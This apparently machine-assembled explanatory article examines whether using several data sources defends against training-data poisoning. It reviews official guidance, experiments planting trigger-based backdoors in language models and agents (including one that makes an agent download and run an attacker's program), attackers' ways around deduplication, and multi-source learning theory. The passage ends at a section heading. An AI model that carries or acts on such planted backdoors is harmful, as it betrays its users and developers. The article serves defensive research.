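# Using Several Data Sources to Defend Against Training-Data Poisoning

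## Data poisoning and the case for using several sources

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change how the trained model behaves. The first known case dates from 2006, when researchers misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms from network traffic, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. The concern is wider now because developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, largely on text from the public web, where almost anyone can write.

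One proposed defence is to draw on several sources of data and trust what they agree on, much as one might ask for a second witness. How well this works for training data depends on where the sources come from and how the developer uses them.

### How developers assemble training data

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large amount of text. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) may need 11 trillion tokens for efficient training. Nobody can read that much, so developers rely on automated steps, and different people can write into the data at each step.

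Collecting training data begins with a crawl, in which software visits web pages and saves their contents. Common Crawl, a petabyte-scale archive of web pages, and Wikipedia both publish regular snapshots of their whole collections. Image datasets often contain only links to the images. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion web addresses with captions, and users have to download the images from those addresses later. Whoever runs a website can therefore put material into a crawl. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could do this deliberately and cheaply, by buying lapsed domain names or by timing Wikipedia edits to its snapshots. The paper also points out that developers trust many people without checking, including the maintainer who publishes the list of addresses and the author of the downloading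 tool.

Next, the developer filters the crawl to remove spam and other unwanted material, and deduplicates it to remove repeated text. Deduplication has to catch near-copies as well as exact ones, since two copies may differ only in formatting or a typing error. Insiders can alter the data at this stage, but outsiders would have to break in. *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, covers attackers who alter data in storage, in transit, or at the supplier before delivery. Filtering also doesn't reliably catch poisoned text that outsiders planted earlier. *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet by the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and their Australian, New Zealand and British counterparts, calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and doesn't prescribe precise methods.

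Deduplication can erase information that any defence based on agreement between sources needs. If a passage appeared on forty websites and the developer keeps one copy, the count is lost unless somebody recorded it first.

The developer then merges the cleaned crawl with other collections, such as encyclopedias, books and computer code. The supplier of a collection can corrupt all of it. Next, the developer trains a general-purpose model on the merged text, a step called pretraining.

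In the last stage, fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on much smaller sets, such as example answers written by people and judgements about which of two replies is better. Contractors usually supply these. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an adversary could infiltrate such contractors, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web. Where a developer keeps training on data from live use, ordinary users can add to that data too. OWASP gives the example of fake accounts that post positive reviews so that a recommender system promotes certain products.

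### General damage and hidden damage

Whether a defender can detect a poisoning attack depends on what the attacker wants. Some attacks lower a model's overall quality. NIST calls these availability attacks because they can make a system unusable. An early example targeted spam filters. The attackers sent spam containing long runs of words that appear in legitimate email, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block real messages. These attacks may require poisoning a large share of the training data, and developers can usually detect them because standard measures of accuracy fall sharply.

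A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first well-known demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. With language models, the trigger is typically a word or phrase, which might cause the model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, or to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a gibberish backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

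An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to behave normally unless the trigger appears. Ordinary tests can miss the backdoor because the developer does not know the trigger and has no reason to type it. NIST also describes targeted poisoning, which makes a model fail on a few chosen inputs without any trigger, and calls it "notoriously challenging" to defend against. A comparison of sources sensitive enough to expose a corpus full of junk may therefore show nothing unusual about a corpus with a few hundred backdoor documents.

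### Two meanings of "use several sources"

A corpus is a body of text or other data assembled for training. A source is a corpus or supplier that the trainer treats as one unit when comparing data. A source's upstream origin is where its content came from, such as a web page, a crawl, an encyclopedia or another model. Provenance is the record of that origin and of any later processing of the data. Two sources with different names and suppliers can still share an upstream origin.

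People who recommend using several sources may mean either pooling or cross-checking. Pooling merges the sources into one training set and discards the source labels. The poisoned documents stay in, in the hope that clean data will dilute their effect. Cross-checking keeps the sources separate and uses their agreement or disagreement to decide what to trust. It can compare single records, by checking whether another source has the same item, or it can compare whole corpora or models trained on different corpora.

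Suppose a developer has five sources, and an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of corrupting each, independently of the others. If the developer pools the sources, the chance that the merged set contains some poison is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, roughly four times the 10 per cent chance with a single source. If the developer instead cross-checks the sources and follows the majority, the attacker must corrupt at least three of the five. The chance of that is 10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵, or a little under 0.9 per cent, which is less than a tenth of the chance with a single source.

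The numbers overstate the benefit of cross-checking because they assume that the developer can tell which sources agree. They may also overstate the harm of pooling. Each source makes up only a fifth of the pooled set, and if dilution weakens poison, more frequent exposure to it may do little harm.

### What official guidance recommends

Most official advice asks developers to verify each source separately and covers neither procedure. In the 2025 information sheet, the NSA and its partners recommend authoritative suppliers where possible, signed records of provenance, formal certification from dataset providers, and cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes, so a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the data since its maintainer recorded the hash. It doesn't show whether the data was already poisoned when the maintainer first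 received it.

For web crawls, which have no trusted curator and no original version to hash, the agencies say developers "should rely on consensus-based approaches". For example, a developer could trust an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt many of them. The agencies report no test of this advice. They also tell organisations that cannot do the necessary checking to avoid web-crawled data until some infrastructure for trust exists, which suggests limited confidence in consensus as a remedy by itself.

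The idea and the example come from Carlini and colleagues, whose paper the agencies cite in the same passage. After proposing hashes for lists of images and delayed or randomised snapshots for Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues considered the harder case of the open web, where any decision about which domains to trust is "ad-hoc at best". They wrote that a developer could respond by "only trusting an image-caption pair if it appears on many different websites", and compared the problem to that of blockchains, which must reach agreement even though some participants may be dishonest. They did not test the idea. They added that any such scheme would depend on knowing how the training process consumes and reconciles the content, and left the solutions to future work. By 2025 the agencies were saying that developers "should" do what the 2023 paper said a developer "could" do, and they cite nothing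 from the years between that would justify the change.

The rule is hard to apply even in this example, because it needs a definition of "the same" image, and images on the web are constantly resized, cropped and re-encoded. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images with a fresh download in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Looser matching would tolerate such changes, but the same researchers warn that an attacker can craft images to fool it. The rule also seems a poor fit for ordinary prose. A caption for a popular photograph may well recur across the web, but an original essay usually exists in one place, so a developer who applied the rule strictly would have to discard it.

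The agencies make two further suggestions. One is to combine several distinct models and take their consensus, because poison may reach only some of them. The other is to add more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, which is effectively pooling. They say this works provided the poisoned examples are few. They test neither suggestion, and for the second they cite only OWASP, which lists extra training data as a way "to try and overrule poisoned data". OWASP also describes splitting one training set at random, training a model on each part and ignoring any model whose output deviates from the rest. It notes that this works less well the more poison the set contains.

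NIST's list of mitigations for generative models includes hash checks on downloads, filtering, searches for backdoors inside the trained model, and application designs that treat the model as untrusted, but not comparison between corpora. Its advice on predictive systems, such as classifiers and intrusion detectors, does include voting among models and cites research for it. One of the earliest methods cleaned a single body of network traffic by taking a majority vote among models trained on subsets of it. This is evidence for a method related to cross-checking, but in a setting far from web text. NIST also describes many defences as empirical measures, adopted because they appear to work, without proofs of security.

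OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, comes closest to a general endorsement of outside comparison. It recommends vetting data vendors and validating a model's outputs "against trusted sources", but again gives no evidence that doing so catches poison. The output check also happens after training, when the poison is already in the model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a change log for guidance revised with partners including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, lists new advice to quarantine and test data before using it internally. A developer can follow that advice with only one dataset.

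### The defence as four premises

The guidance offers very little evidence for cross-checking. For cross-checking to work, four premises would have to be true.

1. Corrupting one source does not corrupt the others.
2. More than half of the sources stay clean.
3. A corrupted source looks different from the clean ones.
4. The trainer acts on the difference.

If all four hold, the corrupted sources are a minority that stands out because the other sources agree with each other. The trainer can then drop the corrupted sources, discard the disputed records or investigate further.

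The first two premises are easy to confuse, but either can hold without the other. In the five-source calculation, premise 1 justifies multiplying the probabilities, which gives a reason to expect a clean majority. It does not guarantee one, because a patient attacker could corrupt three unconnected sources in three separate operations. Conversely, a single event might corrupt two of the five sources and leave the majority clean. The image-caption rule uses a variant of premise 2. It requires a fixed number of websites to carry the pair, so the premise is that the attacker controls fewer websites than that number, whatever the proportion.

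Premise 3 depends on which comparison the trainer chooses. Two corpora can match in vocabulary and topics even though one contains a false claim or a trigger. Honest corpora can also differ a great deal, for example when one consists of news and the other of computer code, which is why premise 4 deserves separate mention. A trainer who rejects every source that differs will lose useful data, and one who has seen many harmless differences may start to ignore differences.

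Pooling does not depend on the last two premises, because a trainer who has discarded the source labels cannot compare the sources. It assumes instead that poison has less effect as the amount of clean data grows.

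## Whether merging several corpora dilutes poison

Dilution protects a developer only if an attacker has to poison a certain fraction of the training data. Suppose a backdoor works once poisoned text makes up 0.1 per cent of the tokens. Merging one poisoned corpus with four clean ones of the same size divides the poisoned fraction by five, so the attacker has to plant five times as much poisoned text. But if the backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, however much clean data surrounds them, the four clean corpora don't protect against it, and each gives an attacker another source to poison.

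Earlier research on pretraining mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues point out that this assumption made attacks on large models look impractical, since developers train larger models on more text, and an attacker could not realistically plant 0.1 per cent of a very large corpus.

### Pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents

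To test the assumption, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found efficient. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the smallest run used 6 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight set-ups, and ran every combination three times.

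Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers prompted the trained models with ordinary openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how improbable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

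The 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The largest model was not much harder to poison, so the fraction of poisoned text did not decide the outcome. The backdoor also emerged at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes.

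Larger models learn from fewer examples, so their greater susceptibility to poison could mask some of the dilution. The runs at half and double the usual data avoid this problem, but they cover only a fourfold range of clean text and only the two smaller models.

Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published intermediate checkpoints. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point and planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent by changing both how many batches contained poison and how much each one contained. (A batch is the group of examples used for one parameter update.) The backdoor's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Packing many of them into one batch made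 them less effective, possibly because the model received fewer separate updates from poisoned data. The researchers also gave the same amount of poison to checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into training. Four fully poisoned batches were enough to plant the backdoor in each case, although the last checkpoint had trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

### Fine-tuning and later clean training

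The fine-tuning experiments varied the amount of clean data over a much wider range. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack. They also trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. That attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80 per cent success, whether the whole set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, mattered far more. On a set of 1,000 examples, reducing it sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

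Dilution did have a small effect in fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5 the researchers fitted the curve

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. On this curve, an increase in n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the β needed for any given success rate by about five. An attacker could therefore offset a hundredfold increase in data with a handful of extra examples. The researchers caution that other formulas might fit as well. Their fitted curve for the Pythia experiments doesn't depend on the amount of data at all.

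Clean data weakens a backdoor more when it comes after the poison. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, later clean examples eventually brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. The decline was slower in pretraining. Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoors faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been introduced. They had too few cases to say why. In one run, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor at first, but this largely stopped after more clean text, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

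Pooling doesn't usually create this favourable order, because shuffling the merged corpora spreads the poison through the whole run, including the end. Training on the most trusted corpus last might help, but Souly and colleagues did not test that as a defence.

Souly and colleagues tested a simulated version of alignment training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to behave acceptably. German output stood in for harmful output, so they fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5, and the same treatment nearly removed it from Pythia. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to remove, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose corrective examples in the same way. The researchers also say they did not assess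 whether backdoors persist through realistic post-training, or whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

### Replications and challenges from 2026

*SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden calls to outside tools, supports the idea that an attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples. It covered 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as backdoored if the attack worked at least 90 per cent of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even where 750 made up 49 per cent of the data. Success was common from about 1,000 upwards, and it showed no steady trend with the poisoned fraction. The clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a narrower test than the one on GPT-3.5. It also shows that the number needed can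 be more than ten times higher for a different behaviour and training set-up.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both questions that Souly and colleagues had left open. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into a command-line agent using only clean data. The poison taught the models to download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, with an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest model. All three models had trained on the same amount of poison, so the larger ones were more vulnerable to it.

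Hu and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for a backdoor triggered by a rare string, which was weaker to begin with. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor worked on 20 per cent of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, but on 1.4 per cent at a rate 200 times lower, which still meant 2,500 poisoned documents. These runs used a single random seed, and the results at the lowest rates were noisy. They suggest that 250 documents is not always enough, since 2,500 barely worked here. They can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their fraction of the corpus mattered, because the corpus stayed the same size and both fell together.

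One result seems at odds with the finding that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour one company over a rival, without a trigger. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 40 tokens per parameter and held the poisoned fraction fixed. The largest model therefore trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest, yet the shift in preference was roughly the same across sizes. If only the count mattered, one might expect a stronger shift in the larger models. The effect may have reached a ceiling, or a general preference may respond to poison differently from a backdoor, because clean text also contains opinions about the companies that can counteract the poison.

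*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why a small poisoned fraction can be enough. It analyses a classifier small enough to solve exactly and derives how strong a trigger must be for an attack to succeed, where strength means how far the trigger moves an input away from ordinary ones. If the model's internal features stay fixed during training, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned fraction. If the model can learn new features, it can develop a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). Merging one poisoned source with four clean ones of the same size cuts π to a fifth, so the attacker would need a trigger about 2.2 times as strong in the first case but only 1.5 times in the second. Experiments on small image classifiers showed the same ordering, but they are weak evidence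 about language models.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) presents the strongest challenge to dilution, having found that clean data can make poison work better. The researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture gave German answers to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not produce the effect.

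Their explanation starts from an ambiguity in the poisoned data. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so nothing in the data ties the German trait to one or the other. Training tends to attach it to the task, because that requires a smaller change to the model. The trait then stays hidden in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve lists of numbers. Clean lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this as a formula for the share L of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger in ordinary conversation:

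L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data. It rises to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples, but stays at 0.03 with any number of unrelated ones. The number of poisoned examples sets a ceiling on L of 1/(1 + c/n_p), however much clean data the developer adds.

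Experiments also showed that resemblance matters, consistent with the formula. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Replacing half of them lowered the rate of German answers from 33.6 per cent to 28.4 or 10.4 per cent, depending on where the new examples came from. So a second corpus may dilute poison somewhat if it is dissimilar, but a similar one may supply the contrast that makes a backdoor emerge.

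That finding is a concern for anyone who merges sets of example answers from different contractors, because those sets tend to resemble each other. It is less clear whether it applies to web-scale pretraining, which Clarke and colleagues did not test. They fine-tuned two small language models, mostly by training only a small set of added parameters. They also found that the effect weakened again once batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. Pretraining with a few hundred poisoned documents in the corpus almost certainly falls in that range, so the result of Souly and colleagues is the better guide there.

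Clean data has also weakened poison in some fine-tuning settings. Clarke and colleagues cite two earlier cases. In one, an attack on human preference data failed when less than about 5 per cent of the data was poisoned. In the other, traits passed between models through unrelated data, as in the German experiment, and taking a quarter of the examples from an unbiased model almost stopped the transfer.

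### Damage to general quality

Dilution works better against poison that degrades a model across the board. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text mixed with gibberish or language-switching examples. For each poisoned model they trained a clean counterpart with the same design, token budget and schedule, and compared the two on clean text. Their measure Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, so a Δ of 0.1 means that the poisoned model's perplexity was 10 per cent higher. It approximately followed a power law,

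Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned fraction of the tokens and C and a are fitted constants. Cutting ε to a fifth divides the damage by 5^a. If a is 1, the damage falls fivefold, and if a is 0.5, it falls by a factor of about 2.2. The exponent drifted with training time and model size, so no single value holds in general. Each comparison kept the total number of tokens fixed, which matches the situation of a developer who fills a set budget from more sources.

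The fractional exponent surprised the researchers, since a simple argument predicts a = 2. A model trained to the best point on clean data is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. A little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance. To explain the smaller exponents, Halder and colleagues assume that much of the useful signal is in rare examples. They solve a simplified model in which q measures how rare the extreme examples are. The damage grows as ε^(2−2/q) when every feature of the data has plenty of clean examples. When each feature has only a few, a single poisoned example can outweigh them, and the damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)). With q = 2, the exponents are 1 and 0.5.

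This suggests why dilution reduces general damage but not backdoors, although Halder and colleagues did not measure whether any backdoor succeeded. Clean corpora contain a lot of evidence about ordinary English, and more of it counteracts gibberish. They contain no evidence about what should follow a trigger that the attacker invented, so adding another clean corpus does not correct the backdoor. Dilution therefore has limited practical benefit, because ordinary accuracy tests can already reveal general damage.

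### Two illustrative calculations

These figures are illustrative, not estimates of real risk. If each of five independent sources has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, instead of the 10 per cent used earlier, the chance that the pooled set contains at least one compromised source is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 per cent. If one such source carries enough poison to create a backdoor, that is also the chance of a backdoor. Independence makes pooling riskier here, because the chance would stay at 5 per cent if a single event corrupted either all five sources or none.

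Now suppose the training budget is fixed at the size of one source, so the developer takes a random fifth of each. An attacker who has planted 250 documents in one source gets about 50 of them into the training set, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. To get 250 in on average, the attacker must plant about 1,250, and a careful attacker would plant about 1,400 in case the sample includes fewer than expected. The attacker therefore needs five times as much poison, which is the best case for pooling as a defence against backdoors.

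This improvement comes from leaving out four fifths of the poisoned source, not from adding the other four. A developer who trained on a fifth of a single source would reduce the poison just as much, and would have only a 5 per cent chance of including a compromised source. The other sources are useful for filling the budget, but that has nothing to do with agreement or with clean text overwhelming the poison.

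Whether needing five times as many poisoned documents deters an attacker depends on how hard they are to plant. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would end up in a training corpus. They multiplied the share of crawled pages with comments (3.4 per cent), the share of planted comments that survive text extraction (71.9 per cent) and the share of those that then survive filtering (5.5 per cent), which gives 0.13 per cent. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the corpus requires attempts on about 190,000 pages, and getting 1,250 in requires nearly a million. Graf and colleagues consider it feasible to target up to a million pages with automated commenting. A comment of some 40 words may be weaker poison than the documents Souly and colleagues used, which averaged 1,680 tokens, so an attacker could need more comments than these figures suggest.

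### One poisoned page in several corpora

The fixed-budget calculation assumes that only one source contains the poison. But corpora that draw on the same crawls can share pages, so a poisoned page on the open web may turn up in several of them. If all five sources contain the same 250 poisoned pages and the developer merges the sources in full, the training set contains 1,250 poisoned documents without deduplication and 250 with it. The table shows the average result when the developer trains on only as much text as one source holds, assuming that deduplication catches every copy.

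| Where the 250 poisoned pages are | What the developer does | Poisoned documents in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| In one source | Samples a fifth of each source | 50 |
| In all five sources, which otherwise differ | Samples a fifth of each, keeps copies | 250, from about 168 different pages |
| In all five sources, which otherwise differ | Samples a fifth of each, then removes copies | 168 |
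| In all five sources, which otherwise differ | Removes copies, then samples a fifth of the rest | 50 |
| In all five sources, which are copies of one crawl | Removes copies, then trains on what is left | 250 |

The figure is 168 because each page has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being in at least one of the five samples. Sharing can cancel all the benefit of the fixed budget. Deduplicating before sampling restores it, but only if the sources differ in most of their other content. In the last row, the developer's five supposedly separate sources are effectively one.

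It is unclear whether repeated copies count as separate doses. Souly and colleagues generated every poisoned document individually, with a different opening and different gibberish, so their threshold applies to 250 distinct documents. They tested nothing between 100 and 250, so their results don't cover even 168 distinct pages. The experiments on company preferences come closest to a test of copies. Graf and colleagues built the poison for each experiment from only 40 question-and-answer pairs, so they had to repeat each pair thousands of times to reach 0.1 per cent of a corpus of tens of billions of tokens. The models' preferences shifted, but Graf and colleagues did not compare repeated text with varied text, so the results don't show how many copies equal one new document.

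Attackers can also evade deduplication by varying their documents. Hu and colleagues had a language model write poisoned documents on thousands of topics in dozens of styles, all containing the same hidden rule. A filter that looks for near-duplicates, or documents with almost the same text, would probably keep most of them. Planted comments are also hard to catch this way, because two pages with the same comment can differ in everything else. Graf and colleagues added a document-level deduplication filter to their simulation, and it did not affect how many planted comments survived.

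In all of these pretraining experiments, the researchers scattered poison through a single body of clean text. They did not corrupt one of several distinct corpora, merge them all and compare the result with training on one corpus alone, so the experiments did not test pooling itself. Poison could be more or less effective in a merged dataset than it was in these experiments. Documents from one supplier often share a template or a style, and Clarke and colleagues suggest that these features could act as triggers when clean data from elsewhere lacks them. They propose removing or standardising source-specific features before mixing, but have not tested this. Doing so would also erase some of the evidence of where each document came from, which a developer would need to compare the sources.

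## Comparing sources when most of them are clean

Cross-checking uses the source labels that pooling discards. A branch of learning theory studies how much those labels help when an attacker controls some of the sources. Its main result is that if more than half of the sources are clean, a learner can overcome the corruption by keeping the sources separate, but not if it merges them first. However, this result concerns average error and assumes that the clean sources resemble each other.

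### The floor on error with one dataset

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that uses a single dataset to find a rule for sorting items into two classes. Each training example is genuine with probability 1 − η, and otherwise an attacker writes it. They proved that for almost any set of candidate rules, no algorithm can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), no matter how many examples it has or how long it runs. They interpret this to mean that a learner aiming for 90 per cent accuracy can tolerate less than about 10 per cent bad data.

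Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, of which the attacker wrote 100. Two candidate rules agree everywhere except on one question, which comes up in 100 of the 900 genuine examples. The attacker uses all 100 bad examples to give the opposite answer to that question. The learner now has 100 examples supporting each answer and has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it will be wrong in 100/900, or 11.1 per cent, of ordinary cases. Ten times as much data with the same bad fraction would still produce a tie, with 1,000 examples supporting each answer.

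*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) studies a stronger attacker, who sees the genuine examples before choosing which ones to replace. If the contested question comes up in 200 of 1,000 examples, the attacker can replace 100 of those with the opposite answer and again force a tie, this time over 20 per cent of cases. The floor is therefore 2η instead of roughly η.

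Both floors assume that the learner always gives the same answer to a given input. In the first example, a learner that tosses a coin on the contested question is wrong on 5.6 per cent of cases on average, whichever answer is right. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that randomised rules can achieve this halved floor in general. Against the stronger attacker, the best possible error is 1.5η, or η if the learner knows how ordinary inputs are distributed. Randomness therefore lowers the floor, but it remains proportional to the corrupted fraction, and more data doesn't remove it.

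### A filter that uses the source labels

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, asked whether the floor disappears when the data arrives in separate sources. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework in which a learner must come close to the best available rule with high probability.) Their setup has N sources with m examples each. An attacker arbitrarily alters a fraction α of the sources, and the other k = (1 − α)N stay clean. The clean sources are random samples from the population that the finished model will face.

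They considered two attackers. A fixed-set adversary controls particular sources from the outset, as when hackers have broken into certain suppliers. A flexible-set adversary reads all the data before picking which sources to alter, up to a limit. It is stronger because its choice of which clean sources to corrupt can by itself bias the remaining data. Both adversaries know the learning algorithm and can coordinate the sources they control.

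To compare two sources, the learner computes their discrepancy, the largest difference in average error that any candidate model shows between them:

d(S_i, S_j) = max over h in H of |R_i(h) − R_j(h)|.

Here H is the set of candidate models and R_i(h) is the average error of model h on source i. Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) explain in *FLEA* why the choice of distance matters. Many common measures of the difference between datasets need too much data to estimate, and classical statistical tests don't guarantee that two similar-looking datasets will produce similar models. A small discrepancy does guarantee this, because every candidate model then has about the same error on both sources.

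The learner trusts a source if its discrepancy from at least half of the other sources is below a threshold, and it trains on all the data from trusted sources. It sets the threshold at the largest discrepancy that chance would plausibly produce between two clean sources.

With five sources, each one has to be close to two of the other four. If three are clean, each of them has two clean neighbours and passes. A corrupted source has only one other corrupted source to match, so it can pass only if it stays close to at least one clean source, which limits the harm it can do. If three sources are corrupted and resemble each other, they all pass, while the two clean sources fail because each has only one clean neighbour, so the filter keeps only corrupted data. The method therefore needs a clean majority, and Iofinova and colleagues note that the problem has no general solution when half or more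 of the sources are harmful.

Konstantinov and colleagues' first theorem bounds the error of this learner. Let s(m) be the largest gap, over all candidate models, between a model's average error on m clean examples and its true error. The argument then has four steps:

1. Two clean sources are each within s(m) of the truth, so they differ by at most 2s(m) and pass the filter.
2. A corrupted source that passes is within 2s(m) of some clean source, and therefore within 3s(m) of the truth.
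3. Corrupted sources make up at most a fraction α of the total, so the error measured on all the trusted data is within s(km) + 3α·s(m) of the truth.
4. A learner that picks the model with the lowest measured error can lose up to twice that gap, once on the model it picks and once on the model it should have picked.

The finished model's error therefore exceeds that of the best candidate by at most 2s(km) + 6α·s(m), with high probability. For many kinds of model s(m) shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so the excess is of the order of

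1/√(km) + α/√m,

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is the error the learner would have if it knew which k sources were clean and used only those, and the second is the price of not knowing. Both go to zero as m grows, so there is no floor. The learner doesn't need to know α, and if no source is corrupted, it does as well as it would by merging everything.

### What the guarantee is worth with ten sources

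Suppose an attacker has corrupted two of a developer's ten sources. Then k = 8 and α = 0.2, and the rate is (1/√8 + 0.2)/√m, or about 0.55/√m. Training on one source known to be clean would give 1/√m. By this estimate, sharing data is worthwhile even with two hostile participants, and Konstantinov and colleagues present the result as a reason for honest parties to cooperate.

Including the constants changes this comparison. The second column of the table uses the theorem's constants, 2 and 6, assuming that s(m) is proportional to 1/√m and ignoring logarithms. All figures are multiples of 1/√m, and lower is better.

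| Training data | Rate without constants | Bound with the theorem's constants |
|---|---|---|
| One source known to be clean | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Ten sources, two corrupted, filtered | 0.55 | 1.91 |
| Ten sources, three corrupted, filtered | 0.68 | 2.56 |
| Ten sources, all clean | 0.32 | 0.63 |

With constants included, the guarantee for ten sources with two corrupted is barely better than the guarantee for one clean source, and with three corrupted it is worse. These guarantees are upper bounds, so the filter may do much better in practice. The comparison also somewhat understates the filter's value, because a developer who knew that a particular source was clean would hardly need a filter.

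The guarantee is weaker against the flexible-set adversary, where the second term becomes α^(1/4)/√m. With α = 0.2 the rate is about 1.02/√m, no better than with a single clean source. Konstantinov and colleagues believe the fourth root is an artefact of their proof, but they did not have a better bound.

Iofinova and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2020 paper, call its algorithm "mostly of theoretical interest". The algorithm drops a source only when manipulation is certain, and its thresholds for certainty require impractically large training sets. Iofinova and colleagues' own method ranks sources by their distance from the others and keeps the closest, so it needs no threshold derived from theory. The bound is useful only if s(m) is small, and for a language model with billions of parameters, the general formulas for s(m) may give values too large to guarantee anything.

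### Why merging first brings the floor back

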